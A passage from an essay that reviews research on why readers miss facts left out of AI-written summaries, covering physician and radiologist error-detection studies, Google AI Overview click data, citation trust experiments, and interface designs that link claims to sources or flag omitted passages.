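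Most of these experiments measured confidence, purchase interest or the wish for more information, and they did not usually require people to identify what was missing. A general warning that "this summary may be incomplete" might make the patient less confident, but the patient would still not know to stop taking apixaban. If the same warning appeared on every summary, readers would also doubt the complete ones. Methods that direct attention to a particular gap, such as rating specific attributes or comparing two products, seem more promising for a reader who has to act on the summary.

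### Doctors checking AI-drafted replies

Subject knowledge helps people notice omissions, so doctors should be good at spotting them in medical text. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

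On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Users have good reason to generally trust a tool that is usually right, but that trust doesn't help them notice when it is wrong.

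Biro and colleagues judged detection from the physicians' edits, so a physician who noticed an omission but considered it too minor to fix would count as having missed it. This could affect omissions more than false statements, because most physicians would correct a false statement if they saw it, but would add a missing detail only if they judged that the patient needed it.

The drafts were also replies rather than summaries. A doctor can check a reply by comparing it with what they would have told the patient, but this doesn't work for a summary of an unfamiliar 50-page document, because the reader can't tell from general knowledge what was on page 37. The physicians' poor results are therefore worrying, since they had an advantage that many readers of summaries lack.

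### Are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

Karkehabadi and colleagues, among others, say omissions are difficult to detect because they leave nothing to verify. This describes the task well, but it does not measure how people perform.

The available comparisons don't clearly show that human readers catch omissions and errors at different rates. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. They conclude that human reviewers miss omissions, but no more often than errors, unlike the LLM judges in their own tests. Fox and colleagues call the comparison indicative only, because they did not test human readers and reviewing drafted replies was a different task. The comparison also rests on only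 four flawed drafts, so one especially obvious omission or one especially subtle false statement could have hidden a real difference.

Radiology reports provide a second comparison. Each has a *findings* section, which describes what the images show, and a short *impression*, which gives the conclusions. An impression that leaves out an important finding is much like a summary with an omission, except that the source is on the same page. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese emergency reports and asked 12 radiologists to find them. Each checked 100 reports, half of them with errors. The errors included 12 omissions and eight insertions (wrong words or phrases, such as "abnormal" for "normal").

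| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 senior | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| 4 attending (mid-level) | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| 4 residents (in training) | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| All 12 | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) |

The totals are almost identical. Experience made a much larger difference than the type of error, which fits the finding that experts notice more gaps. However, Shen and colleagues counted even a single missing word as an omission, such as "no" in "no fracture". A reader can catch that kind of omission by noticing that two parts of the report contradict each other, without having to decide what the impression should have included.

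In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real errors instead of planted ones. Three radiologists checked 300 reports, each with at least one error, and had to assign every error to the right category. The radiologist with ten years' experience correctly identified 62% of "interpretive" errors, which were omissions and contradictions, and 70% of "factual" errors, such as confusing left and right. The other two did better on interpretive errors, identifying 58% and 51% of them, compared with 49% and 41% of factual errors. Wang and colleagues did not give separate results for omissions, which weakens this comparison.

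These radiologists caught a larger share of errors than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study. They may have benefited from looking specifically for errors, which were far more common than in ordinary work, and from having the findings and the impression together. Few people read AI summaries under these conditions, so the radiology results are probably a better guide to what careful checking can achieve than to what readers usually notice.

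How much harder omissions are to notice than false statements may depend on how the reader checks the summary. Someone who reads only the summary can miss a plausible false statement just as easily as an omission. In Kahl and colleagues' study, one AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the notes called it "moderate". Without the notes, a reader would see nothing wrong with "severe". A reader who checks each statement against the source would find this error but could still miss any fact that the summary left out. The difference should therefore be larger for readers who verify the summary line by line than for those who don't check at all or who read the whole source.

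None of these three studies tested that prediction. Doing so would require omissions and false statements of similar importance in the same AI summaries, with some readers seeing only the summary and others also having the source. It would also require far more readings than Biro and colleagues collected. Suppose readers catch a share *p*₁ = 1/4 of omissions and *p*₂ = 1/3 of false statements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly

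$$n \approx 7.84\cdot\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 460$$

independent readings of *each* kind of error. Twenty physicians reading four flawed drafts provide 80 readings in total.

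## Why readers stop at the summary

A reader who doesn't notice an omission could still come across the missing fact by opening the source. Few people do this in web search, where researchers have measured it best. Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages, with links to some of its sources.

### How often people open the sources

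Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, which they had agreed to let an app record. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

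The 1% is approximate, though the true figure is probably small too. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people will have seen a different page in March. They tracked only the first three links in each summary, which misses some clicks, but when a page was linked in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted every click on it as a click on the summary.

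The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because Google doesn't show summaries at random. Searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "when" produced one 60% of the time, and many such questions have a short answer that needs no further reading. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Pew's data to account for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. For a short search that wasn't a question, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when the page had a summary. Other differences between the searches could remain, so Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that the summaries caused the drop in clicks.

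A field experiment from early 2026 does support that claim. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of this group either noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare similar searches with and without one.

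| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches without a click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The same, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| The same, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The Overviews cut clicks to outside sites by 38%. In searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if the Overviews caused the difference. In a later article with slightly larger estimates, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the Overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

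Website traffic shows a similar decline. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to their counterparts in languages that the US launch of AI Overviews presumably did not affect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a drop of about 15% in traffic to the English articles.

People often stop at the results page even without an AI summary. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than half of the searches with AI Overviews hidden led to no outside site.

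All of these figures come from web search, where opening a source means visiting a site the reader may not know. An employee reading a meeting summary may have the transcript open in another tab, and a doctor has a professional duty to check the record. Both may well open the source more than 1% of the time, but the Google studies can't show how much more.

### Why the summary seems to be enough

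The most obvious attraction of a summary is that it saves effort. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found that students researching a scientific question with an LLM used less mental effort than students using a search engine, but explored the question in less depth. In Selker and Wu's *Generative AI’s aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, even people who were sceptical of AI found lists of search results slower and less compelling to work with than AI answers.

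A summary doesn't have to save much effort to change what people do. Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked more when the extension hid the Overviews, yet they found Google just as satisfying and information just as easy to find. They were apparently willing to open pages when no summary had already answered their question. Their equal satisfaction doesn't show that the Overviews included everything important, because people who don't notice an omission have no reason to be dissatisfied.

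Plain wording can also discourage people from looking further. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, a review of how people handle science online, describes experiments in which Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople scientific texts that were either easy to understand or full of technical terms. The easy texts persuaded readers more and left them less inclined to consult an expert. These experiments didn't use AI summaries, but LLMs usually write in the easy style. Dropping a qualifier makes a sentence even easier to read, so it may also make readers less likely to look for the missing condition.

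A confident tone may add to this. Participants in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, a study of LLMs in public health, found AI answers hard to judge because the answers sounded authoritative and lacked the usual clues, such as a named author. One said that "at least with Google, I can verify the source." These self-reports are weak evidence that tone alone makes anyone skip the source.

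Placement seems to matter a lot. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared above all the other results, as more than 80% did. But Google decides where each Overview goes, and it may put those that fully answer the question at the top. Separating the effect of placement from that of content would require showing the same Overview in randomly assigned positions.

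Past experience is probably another reason, though the evidence is indirect. Someone who has used a tool many times without noticing a problem has little reason to keep checking it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the Overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the others. The difference between people with more and less trust in AI information was smaller and not statistically significant. Comfort may partly reflect good experiences, but Agarwal and Sen did not measure how accurate people's earlier summaries had been.

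### Citations that few people check

Links to sources could encourage readers to check an answer, but they can also reassure readers enough that they don't. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own choice, which ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. The citations were relevant web pages for some participants and, for others, pages that the system had found for previous participants' questions.

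People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

ChatGPT wrote each answer before the system searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not sources for the answer and could not have improved it. Participants trusted the same kind of text more because it had bracketed citation numbers.

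Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking it. Over the ten questions, 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one.

Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people checked because they already doubted the answer. But the doubt may have come afterwards, when someone found an irrelevant web address. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because participants chose whether to check.

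The reassurance from a citation is especially misplaced for omissions. A relevant citation is some evidence that a statement has support, but not that the summary includes everything important from the cited page. Google's misleading answer about twins, for example, linked to the page that contained the missing condition.

### When skipping the source makes sense

Nobody can read every source in full. *Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output without the checking that its error rate warrants, so some unchecked reading is perfectly reasonable. Opening the source is worth the trouble if

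$$p \cdot q \cdot L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the summary has left out something that matters, *q* the chance that the reader would find it in the source, *L* the cost of acting without it, and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose a summary gives a café's opening hours, and there is a 5% chance it left out a holiday closure. A wasted trip would take 20 minutes. If checking the café's website would always reveal the closure, it would save the reader one minute on average. If the check takes two minutes, the reader should skip it.

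By contrast, the patient in the invented hospital letter has good reason to read the letter itself, which takes perhaps three minutes. Even if missing the instruction about apixaban led only to a cancelled operation and 40 lost hours, checking would save 120 minutes on average at the same 5% risk. The risk of bleeding is a further reason to check.

This calculation depends on the reader's estimate of *p*, which is likely to be too low because omissions are hard to notice. A patient who has never noticed an omission may estimate *p* at one in a thousand. Checking then appears to save only 2.4 minutes, which is less than the three minutes it takes. The patient is reasoning sensibly from a wrong estimate.

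Long documents are the least attractive to check, even though their summaries have to leave out the most. A 50-page document takes longer to check than a one-page letter, and a reader who skims it is less likely to find a fact the summary left out.

Some readers know that a summary is incomplete but rely on it even when the stakes are high, because they have decided that waiting for more information would be worse. In *Decision-makers’ experiences with rapid evidence summaries to support real-time evidence informed decision-making*, a study of people who respond to emergencies, one field worker said that they would probably not open the full review behind a summary during the acute phase of a disaster, and that the full review was more useful for planning. Another decision-maker said that getting a full review through a librarian could take three or four days.

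### How relying on a summary affects people

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of these results. The researchers had told the model to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

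Participants who saw a summary moved about 0.4 points towards its side on a six-point attitude scale, compared with people who saw none. This is a fairly small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also influenced what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. People who knew less about the topic were more easily swayed by summaries of benefits.

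Xu and colleagues also randomly placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. Summaries at the top had a stronger effect on attitudes, but placement made no significant difference to intentions or policy views. The experiment provides better evidence on placement than Google's own pages can, but it concerns persuasion rather than clicking, and participants couldn't open any of the results.

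By design, every summary in this experiment left out one side's arguments. Unlike the readers of one-sided articles in Gehlbach and colleagues' study, these participants had the missing arguments on the same page, and their attitudes still shifted. But each summary also repeated points from the results, so participants saw one side's arguments twice, which could have changed their attitudes even if they had read and remembered the other side. The experiment had no group that saw a balanced summary, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to omission. Ordinary summaries are also rarely this one-sided.

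**Buying decisions.** Alessa and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment with 70 people, who read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

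The researchers attribute this to framing, a change in how positive or negative the text sounds, but their own tests of summaries complicate that explanation. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 reviews of electronics. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 21% of summaries, depending on the model. Only about 4% changed from neutral or negative to positive. If anything, a typical summary should have made these products less attractive. The buying experiment used selected reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so its summaries may not have been typical.

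Omission is another possible explanation. Alessa and colleagues describe a summary that concentrates on the opening praise of a review that ends with criticism. In their tests, between 5% and 8% of review summaries were clearly closer to the first third of the review than to the middle. Someone who read such a summary could miss the criticism. But a summary can also make a product more appealing by being short and clear, even if it includes every complaint. Comparing two summaries of the same length, one with the main complaint and one without, would test omission directly. The experiment also recorded what people said they would buy, and nobody spent any money.

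Omission is the least likely explanation for the results of *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of the experiments, people used either an LLM or ordinary Google results to learn about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. They could take as long as they liked, and then they wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

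Melumad's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025) reports that the LLM users felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes a further test in which 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the LLM users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

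Melumad and Yun found that LLM users developed shallower knowledge even when both groups received an identical set of facts. The same happened when everyone used Google and only the format differed, with some people reading an AI Overview and others the standard results. A summary can therefore reduce learning even if it omits nothing. Melumad's explanation is that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine information themselves. Omissions would presumably add to the loss, but these experiments didn't measure that.

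Melumad and Yun also tried adding live web links to an LLM's answers. Once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to explore the original sources, and their knowledge remained shallower than that of people who used ordinary search. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might have followed the links.

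## The case for linking each claim to its source

If readers skip the source because searching it takes too long, better links might lead more of them to open it. An ordinary citation opens a whole document and leaves the reader to search for the relevant passage. Supporters of claim links argue that more people will check a summary, and read further, if that passage is one hover or click away. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) designed the links in *Traceable Text* to help readers find and understand information in the source as well as notice hallucinations.

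Linking a claim to its source makes the claim faster to check. For the hospital patient who underestimates the risk of an omission, an expected saving of 2.4 minutes didn't justify reading the whole letter. It would justify a ten-second look at one passage if that look had at least a 7% chance of revealing the omission. The case for using links to catch omissions therefore depends heavily on that chance.

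### How Traceable Text works

Traceable Text shows an AI-written summary beside its source and connects the two phrase by phrase. The software sends GPT-4 three prompts in turn:

1. Write a brief summary for a non-expert, concentrating on what would matter to that reader.
2. Divide the summary into claims that are as small as possible and together cover almost all of it.
3. Match each claim to a passage in the source.

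Linked claims appear in light blue. When the reader hovers over one, the claim and its source passage turn a deeper blue. A hallucinated claim may have no highlight, or its link may lead to a related passage that contradicts it. In one example, a summary reported that a doctor had requested extra tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the link led to a line in the medical note that listed the patient's hypertension as stable.

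The links also work in reverse, so hovering over a source passage highlights the phrase that summarises it. Holding down the Option key highlights every source passage that has a link. Kambhamettu and colleagues left this view off by default to avoid overwhelming readers. The view may be the design's most useful feature for finding omissions, because any passage that isn't highlighted is probably missing from the summary.

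GPT-4 creates the links after writing the summary, so they show where a claim has support but not how the model arrived at it. An earlier prototype by Ramprasad, McInerney and colleagues, described in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (2023), instead tracked which information about a set of trials (patients, treatments, outcomes or main findings) most influenced each word of its summary. They did not test it with readers.

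Medical specialists checked 159 of Traceable Text's links in ten documents and judged 129 completely correct and 12 wrong. In the other 18, the summary differed slightly in meaning from the source. For example, "sore throat and cough" linked to rhinopharyngitis, which often but not always causes a sore throat and cough. Some of the wrong links led to only part of the relevant text, such as one of two sentences, so a reader who trusted the link could miss a qualifier in the other sentence.

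### What readers caught

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and 20 completed the study. The median age was 60. Each person answered eight questions about medical notes and their summaries, half with links and half without. Four of the summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, and physicians had verified the other four. The questions about the flawed summaries were designed so that a correct answer depended on noticing that the summary and the note disagreed. Each question had five options, and participants had to select every correct one.

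| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Average time per question | 1.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The difference was far too large to be due to chance for summaries with hallucinations, but was not statistically significant for verified summaries. Participants felt about equally confident with and without links. Those without links got seven out of eight questions about flawed summaries wrong and apparently didn't realize they were doing badly.

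These results support links as a way to catch false statements. They don't show whether links help readers notice omissions, because the researchers did not test for any. The notes were short, typically about 300 words, so following a link may save more time in a longer document.

Participants also spent five to ten minutes reading one of their own medical notes. Some started with the summary and used links to look up details, while others started with the note and used links to clarify it. Two participants found passages in the note that they wanted to understand but the summary did not address, which are omissions by the usual definition. But the note was open beside the summary the whole time, so they may have noticed the omissions because of the side-by-side display rather than the links.

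Smaller or less direct tests have had more mixed results. In *SummShaper*, Harrison, Evans and colleagues gave five analysts summaries with links to the source and planted two false statements in each of three summaries. The analysts noticed many of them, but one still felt they were "missing a lot of information". Highlighting evidence doesn't necessarily help people detect errors faster. With *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, people took 67 seconds on average to check an answer instead of 73, but the time hardly changed when the answer was wrong (76 and 77 seconds).

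### Links that show the kind of support

A single link can make a claim look well supported when the evidence is mixed. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed link for AI answers to scientific questions. Clicking a sentence splits it into separate claims. For each claim, coloured bars show how many passages support or contradict it, and whether each paper provides the evidence itself or cites another study. The reader can then open a passage in the original paper, with a short explanation beside it, or expand excerpts from the studies it cites.

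This design can expose some omissions. The software searches every paper the answer cites, including those cited for other sentences, so it can turn up a contrary finding the answer left out.

Fifteen students, mostly doctoral or medical, spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with attribution gradients and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that answered questions about the cited papers. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the revisions an average overall grade of 4.00 after gradients and 2.87 after the chatbot. Eight students wrote a revision that included both supporting and contradictory evidence, six of them after using gradients.

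Participants also correctly identified 51% of test items about the evidence after using gradients, compared with 17% after using the chatbot. The comparison somewhat favors the gradients because the researchers chose the items from the gradients' own lists. They also tested only the complete design, so it is unclear which part helped. The prototype is too slow for existing search tools, and it can retrieve only evidence from the answer's source papers that bears on a claim in the answer.

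More detailed links can lower people's trust in a model without changing how much they edit. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written drafts. Participants edited one with a chatbot that had ordinary links to source passages and the other with PaperTrail, which breaks both the chatbot's answers and the papers into claims, matches them and lists relevant claims that an answer omitted. Trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but participants edited the drafts by about the same amount. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and answers took about 90 seconds to appear. The amount of editing is also a crude measure, since adding a missing condition may take only a few words.

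Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that the label "supported" covers too many relationships between a statement and its source. They propose a taxonomy to distinguish direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on an assumption. Suppose a company's report gives its total revenue as $847.2 million. An answer that quotes the sentence needs little scrutiny. An answer that calls the figure "revenue" relies on the reader meaning the same thing by "revenue" and "total revenue". Whether the report supports an answer that describes the company as "doing well" depends on what counts as doing well.

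Labels like these might help readers notice lost qualifiers. When a summary turns a result from one study into a general statement, an ordinary link still leads to a passage that seems to support the statement. An "induction" label would give the reader a reason to check who took part in the study. But the taxonomy from Sarkar and colleagues is an untested proposal, and they acknowledge that almost any inference depends on some unstated assumption. Their labels also apply only to statements in the answer, so they could not mark a fact it leaves out.

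### Checking a summary of many documents

Following links one at a time becomes impractical when a summary covers dozens of documents. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that directs readers to doubtful statements first. It splits each summary sentence into claims and retrieves possible evidence from all the documents. An LLM judge labels the evidence for each claim as supporting, contradicting or insufficient, and colours show which sentences need attention. In one example, a sentence about Hurricane Harvey is partly green and partly red because it correctly describes how the storm intensified but gives its strength at landfall as Category 5 instead of 4.

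The documents appear as cards on a large canvas, and the reader can choose between two layouts. The summary-guided layout puts the most relevant documents closest to the summary and arranges them from top to bottom in the order of the sentences they relate to. The source-guided layout groups similar documents together and places a marker for each summary sentence among them. The position of the marker for sentence *j* is

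$$\mathbf{p}_j=\sum_d \alpha_d(j)\,\mathbf{z}_d$$

where **z**<sub>*d*</sub> is the position of document *d*, and α<sub>*d*</sub>(*j*) is that document's share of the evidence for the sentence. A group of documents with no marker nearby may be a topic that the summary left out. In a collection of 60 news articles, half about business and half about science, the markers gathered in one region of business articles. This revealed that the summary had largely ignored a group of 26 science articles about dark matter and scramjets, a type of high-speed jet engine.

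The source-guided layout can also mislead because each marker sits at an average position. A sentence that draws equally on two groups gets a marker halfway between them, so both groups can look uncovered. A map of topics also cannot show that a summary omits a single fact from a document it otherwise covers well.

Eighteen people tried both layouts and a plain list of documents, with the same claim links in all three. They answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly with either layout and 6.3 with the list. The largest gain, more than 70 percentage points, was in identifying which topics the documents discussed. The layouts made little difference on the three questions about whether the documents supported the summary.

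Participants were not asked to name a topic that the summary had left out. But someone who doesn't know which topics the documents cover can hardly notice that one is missing, and links alone gave participants a poor overview of those topics.

### Citation links in ChatGPT and NotebookLM

Simpler links are now standard in widely used products. In ChatGPT, selecting a citation opens the cited page, and hovering over the citation on a computer shows a preview, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. A Sources button lists the cited pages and other relevant links. But Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reports that OpenAI has sometimes moved the button into a menu, which adds a click.

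NotebookLM, which Google now calls Gemini Notebook, comes closer to Traceable Text. It answers questions about documents the user has chosen. Hovering over a citation shows the full quotation, and clicking it jumps to that place in the document, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*. For very short documents, the tool cites the whole text instead of a passage, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Gangwar (2026), in *Google just closed the gap between Gemini Notebooks and Docs*, reports that Gemini can also draft Google Docs from these collections of documents, with citations in the text.

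OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for software developers, gives two reasons to include citations: they build trust and help readers verify answers. A citation can build trust without helping readers verify anything, since even random citations raised trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete or incorrect, and advises them to check that the source supports the answer. Users who follow this advice may catch a false statement, but they will find an omission only if they keep reading the source.

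### A dropped fact has no link

A claim link has to start from a statement in the summary, so readers have nothing to hover over or click when a fact is left out. More accurate links don't solve this, because a summary could link every phrase correctly and still omit the one instruction that mattered. Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that an easy index into a source could discourage people from reading all of it.

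Supporters can reply that readers who follow a link into the source may find the missing passage nearby. The closest evidence comes from Kambhamettu and colleagues' test of attribution gradients. Participants opened a passage in its original paper a median of 20 times, and six of the 15 clearly looked at other parts of a paper too. Links can therefore lead to further reading, at least among students asked to review the evidence. In ordinary use, people seldom open sources. The researchers did not report whether the six students found anything important that the answer had left out, and none of these studies compared how many omissions readers found with and without links.

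A reader's chance of seeing an omitted passage must also depend on the length of the source. Suppose a summary of a 50-page report has ten links, each of which shows half a page. A reader who follows them all sees at most five pages, or 10% of the report. If the omitted fact is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it appears on screen is no more than 10%, and the reader still has to notice it. Readers are more likely to see a missing qualifier, because it is often in the same sentence as the claim it limits. They are probably less likely to see a topic that the summary skipped entirely, since no link leads to that part of the report.

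The links that are quickest to check may also be the least likely to expose an omission. A hover preview that shows only the quoted sentence leaves out the surrounding text, where a reader might notice what the summary omitted. Opening the document takes longer but shows that text too.

### The hospital letter with links

In the invented example, the summary would have six links.

| Statement in the summary | Linked sentence | What the reader learns |
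|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement on 24 March at 8 a.m. | 2 | The statement is correct |
| Test results were satisfactory | 3 | The statement is correct |
| No food after midnight, water until 6 a.m. | 7 | The statement is correct |
| Take the blood pressure tablet as usual | 6 | The statement is correct |
| You can go home the same day | 8 | An adult must stay with you overnight |
| Call the ward about a fever or cough | 10 | The statement is correct |

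The link to sentence 8 would reveal the condition the summary left out, even in a hover preview. No link leads to sentence 5, the instruction to stop taking apixaban, but a patient who clicked on the statement about the blood pressure tablet would see sentence 6 highlighted, with sentence 5 directly above it, and would probably notice the instruction. This works only because the letter is short and mentions the two medicines together. In a 20-page information pack, the apixaban instruction might be in a section on bleeding risks that no link reaches.

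Traceable Text's Option key would do better, because it would highlight the six linked sentences and leave four unhighlighted: the thank-you, the two sentences about apixaban and the directions to the car park. The patient would still have to decide which of the four mattered, but that would take only a few seconds. It would take much longer with the real consultations that Bedi and colleagues studied, where the same view would have left hundreds of sentences unhighlighted, few of which mattered.

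## The case for marking what was left out

A fact left out of a summary has no claim link, so supporters of omission flags propose marking the fact itself, for example by colouring the source passage or adding a sentence to the summary identifying what is missing.

How a page displays information affects whether people notice gaps in it. According to *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* (2021), people quickly notice an empty cell in a table, and they find missing connections more easily in a coloured grid than in a list of the same data. An omission flag would mark a gap in a summary the way an empty cell marks one in a table.

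### Asking people what is missing

The best experimental support for such cues comes from charts. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people bar charts about energy production, incomes and political regimes. Each chart compared an unnamed place, E1, with the world average or with a few real countries or regions. E1 was deliberately extreme, with one dominant category and others missing or very small. Participants first described how E1 compared with the rest of the chart. They then saw the same charts again and were asked what they would expect to see in E1 that seemed missing or minimal.

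| Comparison shown | Mentioned an absence at first | Mentioned one when asked |
|---|---|---|
| A few real places | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| World average | 30.7% | 88.0% |

Part of this rise comes from how it was measured, because a language model classified each answer by whether it expressed an absence, and the second question asked for one. In the first column, which is more informative, at least half of the answers didn't mention the gap, even though it was clearly visible right next to places that had the missing category.

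*Tellimation* (2026) reports a similar effect in children telling stories, who addressed more than three times the share of gaps in their stories when animations pointed them out.

Someone who has read only a summary can't tell what is missing, so a summary tool has to find the likely gaps and point them out.

### Showing which passages the summary used

The simplest way to reveal gaps is to show which parts of the source the summary covers. *SUMMVIS* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) is an early display of this kind, built for researchers who study summarising models. It underlines phrases that appear in both texts, using a different colour for each summary sentence, and marks words with similar meanings with dotted underlines. A miniature view of the underlining runs down the scroll bar, so readers can see at a glance which parts of a long document the summary drew on.

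The summary probably didn't use passages that have no underlining. Most of a long document has none, so the display, like Traceable Text's Option key, shows coverage but not importance. Matching words can also mislead. Every word of "You can go home the same day" also appears in the hospital letter's sentence, so the underlining would make that sentence look well covered even though the summary left out its condition. Vig and colleagues demonstrated the tool by tracing invented names in news summaries and did not test whether it helped anyone find omissions.

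*Summary Explorer* (2021) describes a display that gives a rough hint of each source sentence's importance by colouring it according to how many models' summaries contain a matching sentence. If most summaries cover a sentence and one doesn't, that summary may have left out something important. But models can all leave out the same important thing. In Sim and her colleagues' test, 19 of 20 summaries failed to mention the collision, so this count would have made the main event look unimportant.

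With dozens of source documents, whole topics may be easier to mark than sentences. On Xu and colleagues' source-guided map, a group of documents with no marker nearby may be a neglected topic. Participants also found the map less mentally demanding than a plain list, with average ratings of 2.83 for the map and 4.11 for the list.

### How CARE decides what to flag

CARE, the checking system by Bedi and colleagues, adds a judgement of importance. It leaves the summary as it is, but puts a blue flag on each source sentence that is probably an omission and a red flag on each summary sentence that is probably a hallucination. The blue flags work as follows:

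1. A language model rates each source sentence as essential (1 point), relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0). It does this five times because its answers vary, and the average is the sentence's importance score.
2. The model also rates five times whether the summary covers the sentence fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). CARE subtracts the average from 1 to get a non-coverage score.
3. CARE flags the sentence if its importance score is at least τ and its non-coverage score is at least γ. These two thresholds are the same for every document of a given type.

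The table applies this rule to five sentences from the invented hospital letter, with invented scores. For sentence 8, four ratings of "essential" and one of "relevant" give an importance score of 0.9. Four ratings of "partly covered" and one of "fully covered" give a coverage score of 0.6, so the non-coverage score is 0.4.

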